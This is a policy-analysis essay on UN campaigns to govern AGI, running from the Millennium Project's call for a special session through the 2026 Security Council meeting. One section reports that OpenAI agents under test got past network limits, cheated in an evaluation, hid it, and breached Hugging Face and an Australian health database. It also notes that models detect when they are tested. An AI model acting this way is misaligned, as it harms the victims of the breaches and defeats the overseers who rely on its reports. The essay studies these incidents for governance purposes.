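On 9 September 2024, two weeks before the Summit of the Future, the Millennium Project wrote to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly. The World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation joined it, and 230 people signed. The *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) proposes that a special session pass a resolution creating a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention on AI, with one part on narrow AI and another on AGI. The convention could then lead to a specialised UN agency.

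The Assembly's president can't grant this, having no vote and little formal power. But the Project soon found a more receptive audience in the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), which invited Glenn to speak at its meeting in Seoul that autumn. The Council consists of all the living former presidents and the current one, according to the Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025). It dates from 1992 and was revived in October 2022. David Wood's blog post on dw2, *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), compares it to Britain's House of Lords, but the Council has less power than the Lords, which can amend and delay laws. It can't vote in the Assembly, propose an item or speak for the UN, and in April 2025 it was still asking for permanent observer status. It does have access to ambassadors, ministers and the sitting president.

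Glenn (2024) reports in *Mini Trip Report Korea* that the former presidents agreed in their Seoul Declaration to form a group to write a statement on AGI for the General Assembly's president, which "would lead to" a special session. They asked Glenn to form and chair the group.

UNCPGA met again in Bratislava in April 2025, with a record 14 former presidents attending. Its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) deals at length with Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. It has one paragraph on AGI, in which the former presidents welcomed the AGI group's interim report, asked for a final version, and wanted it sent to the Assembly's president for "consideration and further action". They did not call for a session on AGI, although in the same document they supported a special session to celebrate the UN's 80th anniversary.

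Slovakia, the host, had the declaration circulated as a UN document under an existing agenda item on strengthening the UN. This put a paragraph about AGI into the Assembly's records and was the closest the campaign came to having a sponsor at that stage. But circulating a document is not a proposal that the Assembly act on it.

### Nine experts and their instructions

The High-Level Expert Panel on AGI had nine members and met online from January 2025. Besides Glenn and Todorova, it included:

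- Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report
- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute
- José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican lawyer at the Future of Life Institute
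- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute
- Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Getting Chinese and American specialists to sign the same text was an achievement. But their terms of reference, included in the Dutch edition of the report, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), left little open. They instructed the members to stress urgency and to concentrate on AGI that does not yet exist, and described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. The panel's main recommendation was to hold that session, so its members had largely confirmed their instructions.

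All nine thought AGI might well arrive within the decade. Two had ties to the institute that helped fund the first phase of Glenn's study, though the report's biographies disclose their positions there. The report presents the recommendations of a group of well-informed, worried people, but not how much other specialists disagree.

The panel submitted its final report to the Assembly's president, then released it on 28 May 2025. In *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the Project told readers to expect official UN briefings "in the coming months".

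### What the panel recommended

The panel's members list six dangers: irreversible loss of human control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, a concentration of wealth and power, threats to human survival, and the loss of AGI's benefits if governments handle it badly. They wanted a special session to consider four remedies. The session would produce at most a declaration or resolution, but it would bring ministers together on AGI alone. The members argued that it would also fulfil the promise of a global dialogue on AI governments had made at the Summit of the Future. Governments instead kept that promise three months later by creating the annual Dialogue.

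**A global AGI observatory** would track research and warn governments early. Carnegie Council (2023) had already published a similar proposal, which MIT Sloan also carried. That observatory would keep a standard database of incidents, such as an AI system helping someone work towards a dangerous pathogen, and would report much faster than the IPCC. Its hardest task would be deciding when to raise the alarm, because AGI has no equivalent of the asteroid network's 1% threshold and companies hold most of the data. The OECD released a set of AI capability indicators in June 2025, which is a start on measurement.

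**An international certification system** is the least developed of the four. Both in the English text on Wood's blog and in the Dutch edition, the paragraph under this heading repeats a general passage about the need for strong governance and doesn't describe certification at all. In later slides, Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, explained that certifiers would identify best practice and verify that a system is secure, under control and not deceptive. The survey suggests how this could work in practice:

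1. A developer applies to its own government for a licence and submits evidence that its system is safe.
2. The national regulator audits the system and decides.
3. A UN agency certifies the national regulator's procedure, so it doesn't have to examine every system itself.
4. Authorised inspectors return without warning to check that the developer is still meeting the terms.

This division of labour would keep the UN agency small and leave enforcement to governments. But a certificate is reliable only if the audit is, and the Scientific Panel has since found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

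**A framework convention on AGI** would follow the pattern of the 1992 climate treaty. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which the panel cites, proposes a similar structure for advanced AI. The panel wanted the convention to define levels of risk, each with its own response, from technical standards at the lowest level to licensing and jointly run laboratories at higher ones. It also wanted "tripwires", meaning capabilities that require people to act once a system has them. For example, governments might agree on a tripwire for models that can design their successors without human help. A company with such a model would have to notify its government and stop training until inspectors had examined it, while a company whose model could only assist human designers would follow the ordinary standards. Governments could sign the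 convention first and negotiate the tripwires later, as they did with emission limits under the climate treaty.

The Project's letter of September 2024 described a path to a specialised UN agency, but the panel asked only for a feasibility study of one, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The panel warned that AGI is far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. By November 2025 Glenn was again urging people to write to their foreign ministers to ask for a session "leading to an International AGI Agency", and to their parliaments to ask for national licensing. He wanted all of this done in three years, but governments had taken two and a half years just to prepare and hold their special session on corruption, on which they already had a treaty.

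### Whether AGI needs its own session

The panel's members argue that AGI needs separate treatment because most harm from today's AI comes from people misusing it, whereas an AGI could form and carry out its own plans. If people lost control of an AGI, they might never regain it. Since treaties and agencies take years to set up, governments would have to start before AGI exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn had made a related point to the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, arguing that initial conditions would determine whether later superintelligent systems benefit humanity.

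The Millennium Project also says that existing agreements don't cover AGI. Its *AGI Background* lists an Assembly resolution, the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration as dealing only with narrow AI, which overstates the gap. The Bletchley Declaration focuses on the most capable general-purpose models and mentions problems of control, and the AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. Neither uses the word AGI, but both apply to the systems that would lead to it.

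The main objection to an AGI session is that its subject is not clearly defined. The Seoul mandate acknowledges that AGI has no universally accepted definition, and the campaign's definition has changed. In the 2023 survey, a system had to be able to edit its own code to count as AGI, while in the panel's 2025 report it had to match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a May 2026 briefing for the former presidents, describes three stages. "Early AGI" matches people across diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn notes that some people say it already exists. "Mid AGI" rewrites its own code and could arrive in two to five years. "Later AGI" is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

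Splitting the term into stages makes it more precise but also shows the problem with the original request. A government that had accepted the 2025 definition might find that AGI had arrived before the session meant to prepare for it. Most of the danger Glenn describes now belongs to the second and third stages, so a resolution on "AGI" would need to specify the stage.

Supporters can answer that vagueness is normal at this stage, since governments signed the climate convention without agreeing how much warming was dangerous. AGI is also no longer a fringe subject. In April 2026 the World Economic Forum published papers on risks and international coordination from its own council on AGI. The panel also cites experiments in which current models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, so it does not rely only on speculation.

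But if the warning signs already appear in today's systems, the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue can take them up without a separate category. If AGI is so different that it needs its own session, governments can learn less about it from today's systems. The best argument for a separate session is probably practical. AGI gets very little time in a two-day meeting that also covers capacity-building, human rights and the digital divide, and loss of control would be a disaster on a larger scale than most of those topics involve.

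### "The United Nations has warned"

Some news reports presented the panel's warning as the UN's own. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens with "The United Nations has warned", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* also attributes the warning to the UN. Both Indian outlets then name the Council of Presidents, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that it can't speak for the UN.

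The mistake was easy to make because the Council's name sounds like that of an official organ and the report is addressed to the General Assembly. The Project's own website also encouraged it by offering governments confidential briefings on "the UN AGI report". The confusion must have won the report more coverage than a think tank's paper would usually get. It probably didn't help with foreign ministries, whose staff know which bodies can speak for the UN and may have wondered what else the campaign was overstating.

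### Looking for a government

In September 2025 Glenn went to New York for the opening of the Assembly's new session. His *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes talks with former presidents about carrying out the recommendations, and a dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, where AGI governance came up. He wrote that briefings for member states were still being arranged, four months after the Project had said to expect them soon.

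The Club of Rome joined the campaign on 16 March 2026 with its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which also went to the Secretary-General, his technology envoy and the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. The signatories asked for a special session and for an AGI working group within the Panel. They also wanted the UNCPGA report sent to member states immediately, with a briefing from the president's office, which suggests that neither had happened in the ten months since the report's release.

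About 40 people signed the call, mostly economists, environmental researchers and futurists, and none signed on behalf of a government. In the Club of Rome's announcement, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn argued that the world couldn't wait a year for the Scientific Panel's first findings. The Panel published them in July, less than four months after the announcement.

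| Date | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Millennium Project and 230 signatories | Special session, convention on AI, eventually an agency |
| April 2025 | Former Assembly presidents | Consideration of the panel's report by the Assembly's president |
| May 2025 | UNCPGA expert panel | Special session to consider four remedies |
| November 2025 | Glenn | Letters to ministers, a session and an agency within three years |
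| March 2026 | Club of Rome and others | Special session, briefing for governments, AGI group in the Scientific Panel |
| May 2026 | Glenn, to the former presidents | Request by member states for a special session, listed "for discussion" |

The campaign is narrower than it looks because the same people appear throughout. Glenn led the study, chaired the expert panel, signed the Club of Rome's letter and briefed the former presidents. Two of his Project colleagues also signed the letter. His May 2026 list of ideas for discussion included "More Club of Rome letters?", a draft treaty from the Future of Life Institute, a resolution for a group of willing countries to study an agency, and model licensing laws through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments.

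The campaign has won press coverage, meetings and a paragraph in a UN document. By May 2026 it had not put AGI on the Assembly's formal agenda, and a request from member states was still only an idea. The Project's August 2026 press release for its final report names no government that has asked for a session. There is also no sign that the campaign influenced the Scientific Panel's mandate. Governments were negotiating that mandate when the UNCPGA report came out, and the Club's signatories later complained that the mandate did not reflect the urgency of AGI.

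The former presidents may still be the campaign's best chance, because each has a government at home that might listen. Slovakia and South Korea have hosted the Council, and a single country can request a session. A majority of the Assembly would then have to agree, including many governments that have just committed to a yearly Dialogue and have little money for another meeting.

### Resistance inside the Scientific Panel

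The campaign's other aim, an AGI working group in the Scientific Panel, looked easier because it needed no vote by governments and Bengio, who had served on Glenn's panel, was now a co-chair. In May 2026 Glenn quoted him as saying there was "unfortunately no AGI working group". One group was looking at misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) and related safety and security issues.

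Bengio said that the members were much more worried about current harms, concentration of power, inequality, human rights, the environment and the needs of poorer countries, which he agreed also matter. He described pushback against anything more hypothetical, from members with links to industry but also from "ordinary academics". For instance, he expected the report to mention AI deception, but not that it could plausibly lead to a loss of control.

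Glenn made this account public, and he had an interest in showing that the Panel was neglecting AGI. But the account is specific, and Bengio was in a position to know. His forecast was somewhat too pessimistic. The Panel's report gave AGI almost no space, but according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a UN information page, the report warned that a catastrophe could come from AI itself as well as from people who misuse it.

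Supporters of a special session took the Scientific Panel's limits as proof that the UN needed another venue. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* called the Panel "an abacus" facing a far more advanced technology and backed the session instead. But Bengio's account also weakens the case for the session. Glenn's panel had concluded that world leaders urgently needed more awareness of AGI, which suggests it thought the main obstacle was that they hadn't heard the arguments. Many of the Scientific Panel's members know the arguments well and still rank other problems higher. A special session would bring together 193 governments instead of 40 experts, and in the consultations before Geneva, governments put building their own AI capacity first.

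## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed at the UN

In May 2026 Yoshua Bengio doubted that his colleagues on the Scientific Panel would agree to say that AI deception could plausibly lead to a loss of control. Many of them found the idea too hypothetical. Over the summer, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked another company. On 21 September the Panel published a brief on how humans might lose control of AI agents.

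Campaigners often say that governments don't act on warnings until something visible happens, and this looks like a clear case. Political scientists call a sudden event that moves an issue up the agenda a "focusing event." Thomas Birkland, who studied how American officials reacted to hurricanes, earthquakes and oil spills, adds that officials and the public must learn of such an event at about the same time, which leaves officials little chance to play it down.

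The claim needs evidence that earlier warnings had little effect and that governments did something after the event that they probably would not have done otherwise.

### The incidents

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary of the September brief, the agents got past limits on their network access, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days in July, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc,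 2026).

There have been other incidents. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in one in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations' systems during similar tests. The victim of the Hugging Face attack kept its own records, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. This makes it hard to believe that the attack was a case of AI companies advertising dangers to make their products look powerful, as many people suspect they do.

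The case that most directly involved a government came to light on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, part of the Medicare insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the breach took place in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

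These incidents only partly fit the idea of a focusing event. They caused little known damage compared with an oil spill, and people were mainly alarmed about what more capable agents might do. Everyone sees a hurricane when it arrives, but the public learns of an AI incident only when a company or its victim discloses it. The Australian breach had no political effect for three months because the people who would have reacted did not know about it.

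### The Panel's brief

The Panel's members defined loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said in the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

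The members traced the misaligned goals to training. Developers reward an agent for a high score, so it may learn to get the score without doing the task they had in mind. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call it reward tampering when the agent interferes with the scoring itself. In both cases, more capable agents are better at finding loopholes and at hiding that they used them.

They drew the obvious lesson from the incident, that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what the agents could do. They were more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, so a safeguard that works today may fail against an agent that understands it. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. In keeping with the Panel's mandate, they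 reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

The brief is the best evidence that the incidents changed something at the UN. The Panel had the same 40 members, co-chairs and mandate in September as in May, and it had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and existing rules, but the first one it published was on AI agents. Members who had dismissed loss of control as speculation now had a documented case to discuss. They had already begun to take the risk more seriously before the attack on Hugging Face became known. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on 1 July that the Panel saw no guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI.

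In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel's brief treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when a company had failed to supervise its own test. They ask why the Panel picked this case first, and why it presented the case as a problem of AI agents at all. They argue that talk of models escaping control makes corporate misconduct look like a technical problem and draws attention away from an existing remedy, holding the company liable.

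The disagreement is mostly about which of Bengio's three conditions to tackle. If OpenAI had sealed off its test properly, an agent with a misaligned goal could not have escaped, and a court could penalise the company for the lapse without any theory of what the agent wanted. This argument is strong for this incident but weaker for future ones, because liability works only if somebody notices the harm and can trace it, and these agents tried to hide what they had done. Tucker and his co-authors are also a little unfair to the Panel, which did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

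### What four speakers asked of the Security Council

Two days after the brief came out, the Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI and international security. France called the meeting while it held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for licensing, on Stanciuc.

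| Speaker | Main worries | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing of the most advanced AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Companies building systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast reporting of incidents; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
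| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, such as biological weapons; capabilities that outrun developers' control | Narrow agreements that every country can support; ways to verify commitments; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did; more open-source AI |

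All four wanted better reporting of incidents. The UN's advisers had proposed a voluntary version in 2024, but governments left it out of the Global Dialogue. So at least one practical warning went unused until incidents occurred.

Amodei's narrow agreements would be the easiest of these requests for governments to accept. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty already prohibits developing by any means. Governments would give up almost nothing by agreeing, but they would gain little unless they could check one another's compliance, and the 1972 treaty has no system for that. His proposal for verification would add more but be much harder to negotiate, since it would mean letting outsiders examine models that a few companies keep secret.

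The company heads had interests of their own. Two of them ran the companies whose agents had caused the incidents, and common standards would also apply to their competitors. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio found such statements insufficient. He said the race between companies was "not a law of nature" but the result of their own choices, and that they could slow down if they wanted to. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, warned against science-fiction imagery and fear. His business depends on people sharing models openly, so he also had a reason to want more openness.

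In September, Bengio recommended several policies to the Council's members, although in July he had defended the rule that stops the Panel from recommending policy. This was not improper, because the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but ambassadors who heard its co-chair call for licensing may find it harder to see the Panel as neutral.

Xinhua's account doesn't mention the special session on AGI that the Millennium Project had sought since 2024, though Bengio had served on the expert panel that recommended one. Existing AI agents had broken their instructions, so ministers could discuss loss of control without needing the term AGI or first agreeing on whether it had arrived.

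### France, China and the United States

France wanted the Security Council to treat advanced AI as part of its normal work. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises France's argument that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in computer hacking, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and that the Council should deal with threats of that kind. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and urged governments to write common rules within the UN. But the day before, President Macron had told the General Assembly that France would take part in the race to build the most advanced models, and that governments must be able to audit them.

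China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance. This position is consistent with China's support for the Scientific Panel, and China gives up little by taking it while American companies have the most advanced models and would be the first affected by any restrictions.

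The United States rejected the idea. President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", told the Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objected to where talks might lead, as the American delegate had over the Panel in February. He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

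Russia partly agreed with the Americans. Its deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI, but said each country should decide how, and any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. Consensus would let Russia, like any other participant, block an agreement.

The American position matters more in the Security Council than in the General Assembly. Only the Council could impose binding rules on AI, and the United States, home to the most powerful AI companies, can veto any resolution that would impose duties on countries or their companies. It could not stop France from holding a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as the agenda. The Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did in February, but it can only make recommendations.

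### Washington and Beijing

The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. President Xi arrived on a state visit the same week as the Council meeting, and the two governments reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

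Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and gets into the computers of a port in southern China. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers and can't tell whether a company has lost control of its software or the American military is preparing an attack. If an American official uses such a channel to explain what happened within hours, and gets the company to stop the agent, the incident may end there. Astronomers had a similar reason to share data about asteroids, since people could mistake an asteroid exploding in the sky for a weapon.

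The call can happen only if the official knows about the incident. Australia, a close American ally, did not hear about the breach of its health portal for about three months. A channel between governments can carry warnings only as quickly as companies report incidents to their own authorities, and each country has to set those reporting rules in its own law. The Chinese side would also have to believe the explanation.

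Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) compares the two sides' accounts, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) covers a further claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| What the two countries are said to have agreed | Who said so | Status |
|---|---|---|
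| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (September) | The US government | Announced as an arrangement between the two governments |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed (November) | Trump | No details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November) | China's account of the talks | A general principle |
| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent | In no written statement released after the talks |

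Of these, only the September arrangement sets up something that officials could use. Bessent's claim would be the most important if both governments had written it down, as they did on a similar question in November 2024. President Biden and Xi agreed then that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is much harder to hold a government to a remark that only one side reports than to a published sentence, which officials can quote back to it years later.

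### How much the incidents explain

In the 2026 general debate, the General Assembly's yearly round of national speeches, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights (quoted in Shang, 2026, *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*).

This comparison is poor evidence of the incidents' effect. The earlier count comes from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the comparison covers the whole period in which chatbots became part of ordinary life. Isolating the effect of the incidents would require the count for 2025. If that was already over 100, the summer of 2026 added little. The count also treats all mentions alike. President Lee of South Korea spoke mainly about sharing the benefits of AI fairly, and his speech counts the same as a warning about loss of control.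 The word that stood out above all others in the debate was "peace", according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a UN News summary.

The trend is clearer in the Security Council's record. Much of the following comes from Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

| Date | Meeting on AI | Convened by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting | Britain |
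| December 2023 | Informal meeting on hate speech and false information | Albania and the United Arab Emirates |
| December 2024 | Second formal meeting | United States |
| April 2025 | Informal meeting on safe and inclusive AI | Greece, France and South Korea |
| September 2025 | High-level debate | South Korea |
| September 2026 | Ministerial meeting on safety risks | France |

The Council had met on AI in the same week a year earlier, before any of these incidents. At that meeting, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives, according to the United Nations record. France would very likely have held a meeting on AI in 2026 even without the incidents, but they probably explain why it was about loss of control rather than AI in general, and why Hugging Face was there. The Australian breach can't have been a reason for the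 meeting, because the prime minister disclosed it on the day ministers met. It made a meeting that governments had already planned look more urgent, as the Chelyabinsk meteor had done for an earlier one.

Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes leaders' push for stronger AI safeguards to warnings by company insiders as well as the incidents. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to deliberately slow automated AI development when necessary. Insiders might have been less worried, or less persuasive, without the incidents, so the two causes are hard to separate.

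The Panel's existence also mattered a great deal. Governments took 17 months to get from promising a panel to appointing its members. If they had started only after the attack on Hugging Face, the members might not have met before 2028. Instead, the Panel published an assessment about two months after the attack. The incidents gave it a subject, but it could respond only because governments had already negotiated a resolution.

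The incidents probably did cause the three remaining changes. The Panel took up loss of control sooner and more directly than it would have otherwise, the Council discussed it, and the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents, which would be hard to explain if there had been no incidents. The gain is mostly in attention, one of the stages an issue passes through at the UN. The Council meeting was a briefing, where members made statements and had no text to vote on.

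Governments produced one text that week, though outside the UN's procedures. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls and proposed much stricter measures: licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. He asked "every country", not the UN, to enforce these measures in its own market.

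Secretary-General Guterres has been asking for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems since his Geneva speech in early July, before most of the incidents became known. In September he asked the Assembly for an AI risk-management framework with independent oversight. On 24 November, at a Council debate on conflict and new technology, he asked for both again, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers accountable.

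An incident does not remove the obstacles he faces. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies still disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards are needed and who should set them. Unlike the delegates in Vienna when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded, ministers in September 2026 also had no finished proposal to adopt while the alarm lasted. They had a scientific brief, several lists of suggestions and a few declarations, but no draft treaty on advanced AI.

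## Which explanation fits the cases

The table compares the main proposals. The last column gives the furthest stage each one reached: attention, a formal agenda item, an adopted text or a standing body.

| Proposal | What governments adopted | Years to a result | Sponsor | What they dropped | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End growth in population and industry (Club of Rome, 1972) | Nothing; they welcomed "sustainable development" in 1987 | None | None at the UN | The limits | Attention |
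| Climate task force and possible convention (Villach scientists, 1985) | The IPCC, then a framework convention | 3 and 7 | Head of UNEP; United States for the panel; Malta in the Assembly | Scientists' control of the assessment | Standing body |
| Asteroid warning network and planning group (Association of Space Explorers, 2008) | Both | 5 | Action Team 14 of COPUOS | Running telescopes; a funding policy | Standing body |
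| Asteroid oversight group (same report) | Nothing | None | Action Team 14, until 2012 | The whole group | Formal agenda item |
| Guardian, commissioner or envoy for future generations (from 1992) | They "took note" of an envoy | 32 for the phrase; none for the post | Malta, then the Secretary-General | The post | Adopted text |
| Scientific panel on AI (academics, about 2019; Advisory Body, 2024) | A panel of 40 experts | About 6, or 1 from the advisers' report | Secretary-General | Global fund; incident sharing | Standing body |
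| Special session on AGI (Millennium Project, 2024) | Nothing | None after 2 | None | The session | Attention |

Persistence doesn't explain much here. The post for future generations is one of the oldest proposals and still has no office, while the AI panel came about a year after the advisers' report.

Political scientists offer at least four explanations for results like these. Each is worth having only if some result would count against it.

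### Ideas and the "Third UN"

One view is that new ideas change what governments want. Carayannis and Weiss (2021), in *The 'Third' UN*, write that ideas let people redefine their interests and form new coalitions, and that institutions take up ideas, which then show up in budgets and staffing. One test of whether an idea has changed what governments want is therefore whether they spend money on it.

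"Basic needs" does fairly well on this test, since several UN bodies built it into their programmes in the 1970s. "Future generations" does badly, because governments adopted a declaration on the subject but within a year a budget committee declined to pay for one official. *The Limits to Growth* reached more readers than any other document in these cases, but no government budgeted for an end to growth. The asteroid case doesn't test this view, because every government already wanted to prevent an impact.

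Carayannis and Weiss also explain where the ideas come from. They call the member states the First UN, the UN's own staff the Second UN, and the outsiders who help both of them think the Third UN. These outsiders include scholars, consultants, think tanks, campaigners, companies and the media. Among their examples are the economists Mahbub ul Haq and Amartya Sen, whose work on human development put people rather than goods at the centre of economic policy. Struett (2022), reviewing their book *The “Third” United Nations*, adds the ban on land mines and the International Criminal Court as examples. He also agrees with them that leaders speak more freely once they have left office. The former Assembly presidents, for example, endorsed work on AGI that a serving president would have found awkward, but they no longer had the power to act on it.

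The Third UN is such a broad category that a researcher could find it behind almost any UN decision. Anyone can join or leave at any time, and a professor or journalist played some part in almost every decision. Carayannis and Weiss do make one testable claim, that new thinking will come from neither governments nor UN staff, but past cases count against it. Sweden's government proposed the Stockholm conference, and quarrelling agencies in Washington designed the IPCC. Carayannis and Weiss cite the IPCC as conclusive proof that the UN can draw on outside experts, but they do not mention that the United States pushed for that design partly to control such experts.

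They concede that outsiders can't solve global problems without state sponsors and help from UN staff. They also mention that UN officials sometimes credit a proposal to an outside source so that they can deny responsibility if it goes badly. This makes influence harder to trace, because when the Secretary-General's staff list a think tank's paper among their sources, the think tank may have supplied the idea, or an official may have cited the paper as cover for their own idea.

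In *ECOSOC is dead, long live ECOSOC*, Weiss goes further and calls ideas arguably the UN's most important contribution in 65 years. He bases this on 17 books and an oral history from a project on the UN's intellectual history, which he helped direct. These provide a lot of evidence that the UN has had ideas, but a project set up to study ideas was less likely to find that money or power mattered more.

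### Experts under uncertainty

Peter Haas's theory is more precise about who matters. An epistemic community, as defined by Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, is a network of recognised professionals who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- tests for what counts as valid knowledge
- a practical policy aim

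Leaders who don't understand a technical problem, especially after a shock, ask these experts to explain it. The experts frame the problem and narrow the options, and some of them take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. Haas argues that, unlike lobbyists, they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence contradicted their beliefs about causes.

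If he is right, governments should follow expert advice most closely where the experts agree and the question is technical. Astronomers rarely disagree for long about an asteroid's orbit, and governments accepted a warning network run on the astronomers' terms. But the specialists who reviewed the astronauts' plan also strongly supported a UN body to set policy, and scientific doubt does not explain why governments dropped that body and kept the network.

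The climate case divides in a similar way. Scientists got the subject onto the agenda and then lost control of the assessment. This is consistent with Haas's account, since he cites earlier research in which governments were no more willing to give up autonomy on technical questions than on security, and became less willing to coordinate once they saw the political downsides.

The theory fits the failed AGI session well. The nine members of the UNCPGA panel shared aims and beliefs, but many other specialists dispute how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. In Haas's scheme, people who share a goal but rely on disputed knowledge are an interest group or a social movement, and governments have no particular reason to defer to them.

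Haas's theory fits the Scientific Panel on AI less well. Governments were uncertain and appointed experts, as Haas would expect, but the 40 members had no agreed view for anyone to defer to, and they still disagree about AGI. The theory doesn't cover the campaign for future generations, because the campaigners share a moral position and no measurement could settle whether unborn people need a commissioner.

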